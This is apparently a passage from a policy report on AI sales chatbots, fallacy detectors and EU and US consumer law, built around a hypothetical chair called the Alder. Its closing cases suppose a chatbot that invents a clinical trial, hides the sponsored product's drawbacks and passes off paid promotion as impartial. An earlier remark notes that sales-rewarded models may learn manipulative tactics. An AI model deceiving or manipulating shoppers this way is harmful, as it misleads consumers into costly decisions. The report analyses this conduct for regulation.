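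The advice to question the seller should therefore be limited to questions whose answers the shopper can check elsewhere. Asking "What does it cost to return this chair?" produces a figure to compare with the shop's written terms, while asking "Are you sure it's good for my back?" is likely to produce more sales copy. Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers.

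Consumers may help themselves a little by rewording what they ask a chatbot. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested 440 prompt variations and found that turning a statement of opinion into a question reduced the models' bias towards agreement by 24%. Asking "Is the seat too deep for someone of my height?" is therefore probably better than saying "I think the seat is too deep", although a chatbot instructed to sell might behave differently.

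Many shoppers won't question what an AI tells them. BCG's think tank, the Henderson Institute, describes an experiment in which people using GPT-4 did 23% worse at a business problem than people without it. Even those warned that GPT-4 could be wrong did not challenge its answers.

### What warnings can cost

A false flag could drive customers away from an honest seller. If one claim in ten were fallacious, about two thirds of the flags from the best detector in Touché's competition would be wrong. People may also punish a company more than they would a friend. *Deceptive rhetorical devices used in public and medial discourse* (Beisecker and Schlereth, 2022) reports on a study of 416 people recruited through a German survey panel. Participants reacted more strongly to fake news from a company than from a personal contact, and were more likely to stop following the company or leave the platform.

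An explanation may make a detector's mistaken flag more harmful. In a study of 589 people, Danry (2025) found that an AI reduced belief in true headlines more when it gave a deceptive explanation than when it only called them false. A detector's explanation of a mistaken flag could be just as convincing, even though it isn't meant to deceive.

Asking a question is less risky than giving a verdict. If the tool shows the question "Are parts easier to get for popular chairs?", an honest seller can answer yes and explain why. But the question may still sound like an accusation to some shoppers, so the tool's makers should test whether it puts shoppers off honest sellers.

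Warnings might also make people distrust everything a chatbot tells them. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in generative AI. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and the confidence interval excludes drops of more than about 2.4. But a person can keep trusting AI in general and still reject a good argument from the chatbot they are using. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure reduced the estimated persuasive effect on all 60 policy issues, and the chatbot presumably had a good case on some of them. People who saw the disclosure also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

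Some distrust of a paid promoter is reasonable, but it harms shoppers when they discount good and bad arguments equally. A reliable detector could work better than a general warning because it would flag only the bad arguments. Neither experiment tested whether warned people could still tell good arguments from bad ones.

Finally, shoppers might come to depend on the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone after these discussions, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start.

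All the participants used the AI, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the decline. Their unaided accuracy before each session's discussion did not change significantly, so a general loss of skill is also less certain. The AI in this study argued for the right answer, and a tool that asked questions instead might give people more practice at judging for themselves. A shopper who always has an accurate tool would also lose little by depending on it.

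Depending on the tool for things it can't detect would be more dangerous. Lim and colleagues raise the problem of implied truth, in which marking some text as doubtful makes the rest look reliable. A page about the Alder could omit the cost of returning it and still get no flags, because it contains no fallacy. The tool could display a note that it does not check facts, prices or omissions, but shoppers may skip it like any other small print. Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with actual users.

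## What a detected fallacy is worth in law

If warnings don't protect shoppers, a consumer group can take its findings to a regulator. Suppose it reports the sentence "The Alder is our best-selling chair, so it's the right one for your back", and everyone agrees that this is a fallacy. The regulator can't act on the fallacy alone, because neither EU nor US consumer law prohibits bad arguments. The regulator must show that the ad misleads people about something that matters to their decision.

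The sentence may well do that, because it asserts its conclusion as well as arguing for it. A shopper could reasonably conclude that the Alder is good for backs. If a proper trial shows that it is, the seller has argued badly for a true claim and has probably broken no law. If the seller has no evidence about backs, the problem is the claim itself, which would be just as unlawful without the argument. A fallacy is still a useful clue that evidence is missing, since a seller with a good trial would probably mention it instead of the sales figures.

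### Misleading ads in the European Union

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere, and it makes no exception for text written by a machine.

Article 6 of the directive covers misleading actions. A regulator must show that the ad contains false information, or that its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every statement is correct. The deception must concern a matter the directive lists, such as the product's price, main characteristics or expected results. The deception must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

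Article 7 covers omissions. The regulator must show that the trader left out or obscured information the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hid the message's commercial purpose. The effect on the consumer's decision is again part of the test. EU law can therefore apply to selective emphasis.

Under Article 12, authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader fails to do so.

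The "average consumer" test is the hardest part of a case about reasoning. The directive describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a seller can argue that such a person would see through a weak argument. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions, but held that a bank does not automatically act unfairly by presenting a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together. A regulator can argue that a particular fallacy misleads reasonable people, but it needs evidence of that effect.

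### Deception, substantiation and puffery in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It judges an ad by its overall impression, so an ad can be deceptive even if each sentence is literally true.

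Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for their objective claims before they publish them. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of the research and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have at least that level of proof.

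Sales records would substantiate the Alder ad's premise, "best-selling", but not its conclusion, "the right one for your back". The argument is a fallacy because of this same gap between premise and conclusion. Someone who asks Walton's critical questions about an ad will therefore often identify the evidence that a regulator should request from the seller.

Puffery is the main exception. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and the EU directive tolerates exaggerated statements not meant to be taken literally. "Say hello to happier Mondays!" is safe under both. "Best-selling" is not puffery, because sales records can prove it wrong. "The right one for your back" falls in between. The seller would call it an opinion, but a man who has just described his backache to a chatbot will probably take it as a claim about his health, so a conversation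 can make vague praise more specific.

The puffery exception protects much of what AI sellers write. In the e-book experiment, superlatives and emotional language showed the largest gap between sponsored and other books, and a court would probably treat most phrases like "an absolute masterpiece" as puffery.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act looks like a better fit for bad reasoning because it bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Its Article 5(1)(a) has four main elements:

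1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a practice is prohibited only if all the conditions are met. A fallacy detector's finding would at best help establish the first. An openly stated bad argument is not subliminal, and it may be an honest mistake.

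The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for a chatbot trained with a reward for sales, since it may have learned manipulative tactics that no one asked for. A seller would reply that the word "purposefully" requires some intent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but the law firm Wiggin points out that they are not binding.

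The requirement of significant harm will exclude most advertising. Buying the wrong £400 chair is probably not significant harm. A chatbot that persuades someone with diabetes to replace insulin with a supplement would be a much stronger case. The Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* lists significant harm as a condition of that ban too.

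### Rules for chatbot advertising in December 2026

ChatGPT's ads were due to reach Europe in the last week of August 2026, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The deadline for the extra duties is the end of December, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). These duties include assessing risks and, as Rijo's *Explaining VLOSE* describes, keeping an archive of ads under Article 39.

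Such an archive would be a good place to run a detector, because it has to include the content of each ad and the name of whoever paid for it. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties attach to ChatGPT's search function, which leaves room for dispute over whether the archive must cover ads under conversations that involve no search.

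The biggest change is still a proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Published on 11 November 2026, it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation but keep the directive's substance. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The directive remains the law until the new rules apply, which would be 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

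Several of its provisions would affect AI sellers. Article 10 would ban website and app designs that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a leaked draft of that list, which included false or unfounded statements about a product's popularity. If the published version keeps this entry, it would cover a best-seller badge on a chair that sells badly, but not a true badge that a chatbot offers as proof that the chair is good for backs.

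Article 26 covers AI agents that can make purchases for consumers, including a shop's own assistant. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty. But the article covers only software that can carry out actions with legal effect, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that recommends the Alder and leaves the man to buy it himself. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

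In the United States, the FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July 2026 about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the statement targets companies that change a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller summarises the FTC's theory as being that consumers expect maximally accurate answers, so steering a model towards aims they don't expect is deceptive unless the company discloses it. The same reasoning could cover a model steered to favour a hidden sponsor.

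State authorities have also started to ask about chatbot ads. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York subpoenaed OpenAI's records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The investigation does not itself establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### Three messages from the Alder's chatbot

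Suppose the chatbot sends a different message to each of three customers with bad backs. The first says that a famous footballer recommends the Alder for back pain. The second says that the Alder reduced back pain in 87% of users in a clinical trial, but there was no trial. The third lists true drawbacks of four rival chairs but omits those of the Alder, the sponsored product, which has just as many.

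| Message | Would a good fallacy detector flag it? | Is it unlawful? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballer's recommendation | Yes | Not because the footballer lacks expertise. Possibly because of hidden payment or an unsupported health claim | The contract, what the footballer said, and the seller's evidence about backs |
| Invented trial | No | Yes, under the EU directive and US deception law | A record of the message and a request for the trial |
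| Caveats only for rivals | No | Possibly, as a misleading omission or hidden promotion | Product facts, payment records, and answers with and without the sponsor |

A seller may quote a footballer who likes the chair. If the footballer never said it, the message is false. If the seller paid for the recommendation and the chatbot presents it as independent, the likely offence is the missing disclosure. The FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) tells people who endorse products to disclose their relationship with the brand, and the EU proposal would require influencers to use the word "advertisement" or the phrase "commercial collaboration". Disclosure would make the message more honest, but the footballer would still have no expertise in back health. The strongest case against the message is that it conveys a health claim, which the seller must be able to support with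 better evidence than a footballer's opinion.

The invented trial is the easiest case. The number is specific, it concerns the result a buyer can expect, and it would matter to anyone with a bad back. A regulator needs a copy of the message and must ask the seller for the trial. Neither law requires intent, so it doesn't matter that a language model made up the figure without anyone's knowledge. The AI Act would probably add nothing, because significant harm is unlikely.

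The third message most resembles how the models sold books. In the EU, the regulator could argue that the chatbot hid its commercial purpose, or that it left out drawbacks a buyer needs to know. For the second argument, the regulator would have to show that the Alder has those drawbacks and that they matter enough to change a buyer's decision. Comparing the chatbot's answers with and without the sponsor could show that the missing caveats were part of the promotion. The e-book experiment is some evidence that one-sided descriptions change choices, at least between free books.

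US law offers a similar route if the chatbot presents itself as impartial. In 2020, the loan-comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it sold places in rankings it described as objective. A clear "Sponsored" label would weaken such a case because the law could treat the promotion as disclosed, but most customers might still follow it. In the e-book experiment, the label had no significant effect on what people chose.

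### Should the law judge reasoning?

A shopper who buys the wrong chair because of a bad argument loses as much money as one who buys it because of a lie. If the law punishes only false statements, a careful seller can mislead customers with true ones, and AI makes it easy to write a different message for each customer. The law firm Hogan Lovells concluded, before ChatGPT's designation, that no existing set of EU rules fully captured the risks of AI agents and chatbots. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that its proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to games, so we can infer little from it about how much harm bad arguments cause.

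In the United States, the main objection to banning fallacies is freedom of speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and an arbiter of logic would be worse. Fentonmiller adds that the Supreme Court gave video games full constitutional protection even though companies sell them for profit. The objection is serious for a chatbot's answers on politics but weaker for advertisements, because US courts give commercial speech less protection and misleading commercial speech none. Even so, a ban on fallacies would cover advertisements that draw a poor inference from a true sales figure, and these aren't always misleading.

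Legal certainty is the better objection to a ban. A company should be able to know whether an ad is lawful before publishing it, but even trained readers often disagree about whether an argument is fallacious. If sellers could be fined for fallacies, they would have good reason to replace arguments with slogans, because puffery is safe. "The Alder, for happier Mondays" is harder to criticise than "The Alder is our best seller, so it's right for your back", but it gives the customer less information.

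A narrower rule would avoid most of this. The law could require a seller to have evidence for any factual conclusion that its ad leads reasonable people to draw, however good or bad the argument is. US substantiation law largely does this already, and the EU directive comes close. For omissions, the law could require sales chatbots to give the same few facts about every product, such as its running costs, the cost of returning it and who paid for the recommendation. A court can check whether a chatbot gave these facts without classifying any arguments.

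### Using a detector's output

A regulator could use a detector to decide what to read first. Staff could then ask sellers for evidence for the flagged claims that concern health or large sums of money. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged claims, where they would find any invented trials.

Argument mining may be more useful here than fallacy detection. A program that identifies each ad's conclusion, even when the seller leaves it unstated, gives the regulator a list of claims that need evidence. The program doesn't have to judge whether the argument is good, which is the task that detectors and trained readers do worst.

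A detector's flag would be poor proof in a particular case. If only one claim in ten is fallacious, most flags from even the best detector in Touché's competition would be wrong, so a flag alone would not show that a claim was probably fallacious. Even if the flag were correct, the regulator would still have to prove that the ad misled people and that this mattered to their decision. If the detector is a language model, the seller's lawyer might get a different result by running the same ad through it with a different prompt.

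An expert witness could make better use of the detector's output. The expert would explain in their own words why best-seller status is weak evidence about a product's effect on backs, and could use the detector to estimate how often the chatbot made the same argument across thousands of logged conversations. US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so the expert would need results from a test of the detector on similar sales copy, including sound arguments that resemble the fallacy. The regulator should also keep the exact text, the prompt and the detector version, because an ad that a model wrote for one shopper may not exist anywhere else.

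The expert can say that the argument is bad, but finding out how shoppers understood it takes a survey. Researchers might show 300 people the page with the Alder sentence and another 300 the same page without it, then ask both groups what the page says about the chair. If 45% of the first group and 10% of the second answered that the chair helps with back pain, the regulator would have good evidence that the sentence conveys a health claim, and could then ask the seller to support that claim.
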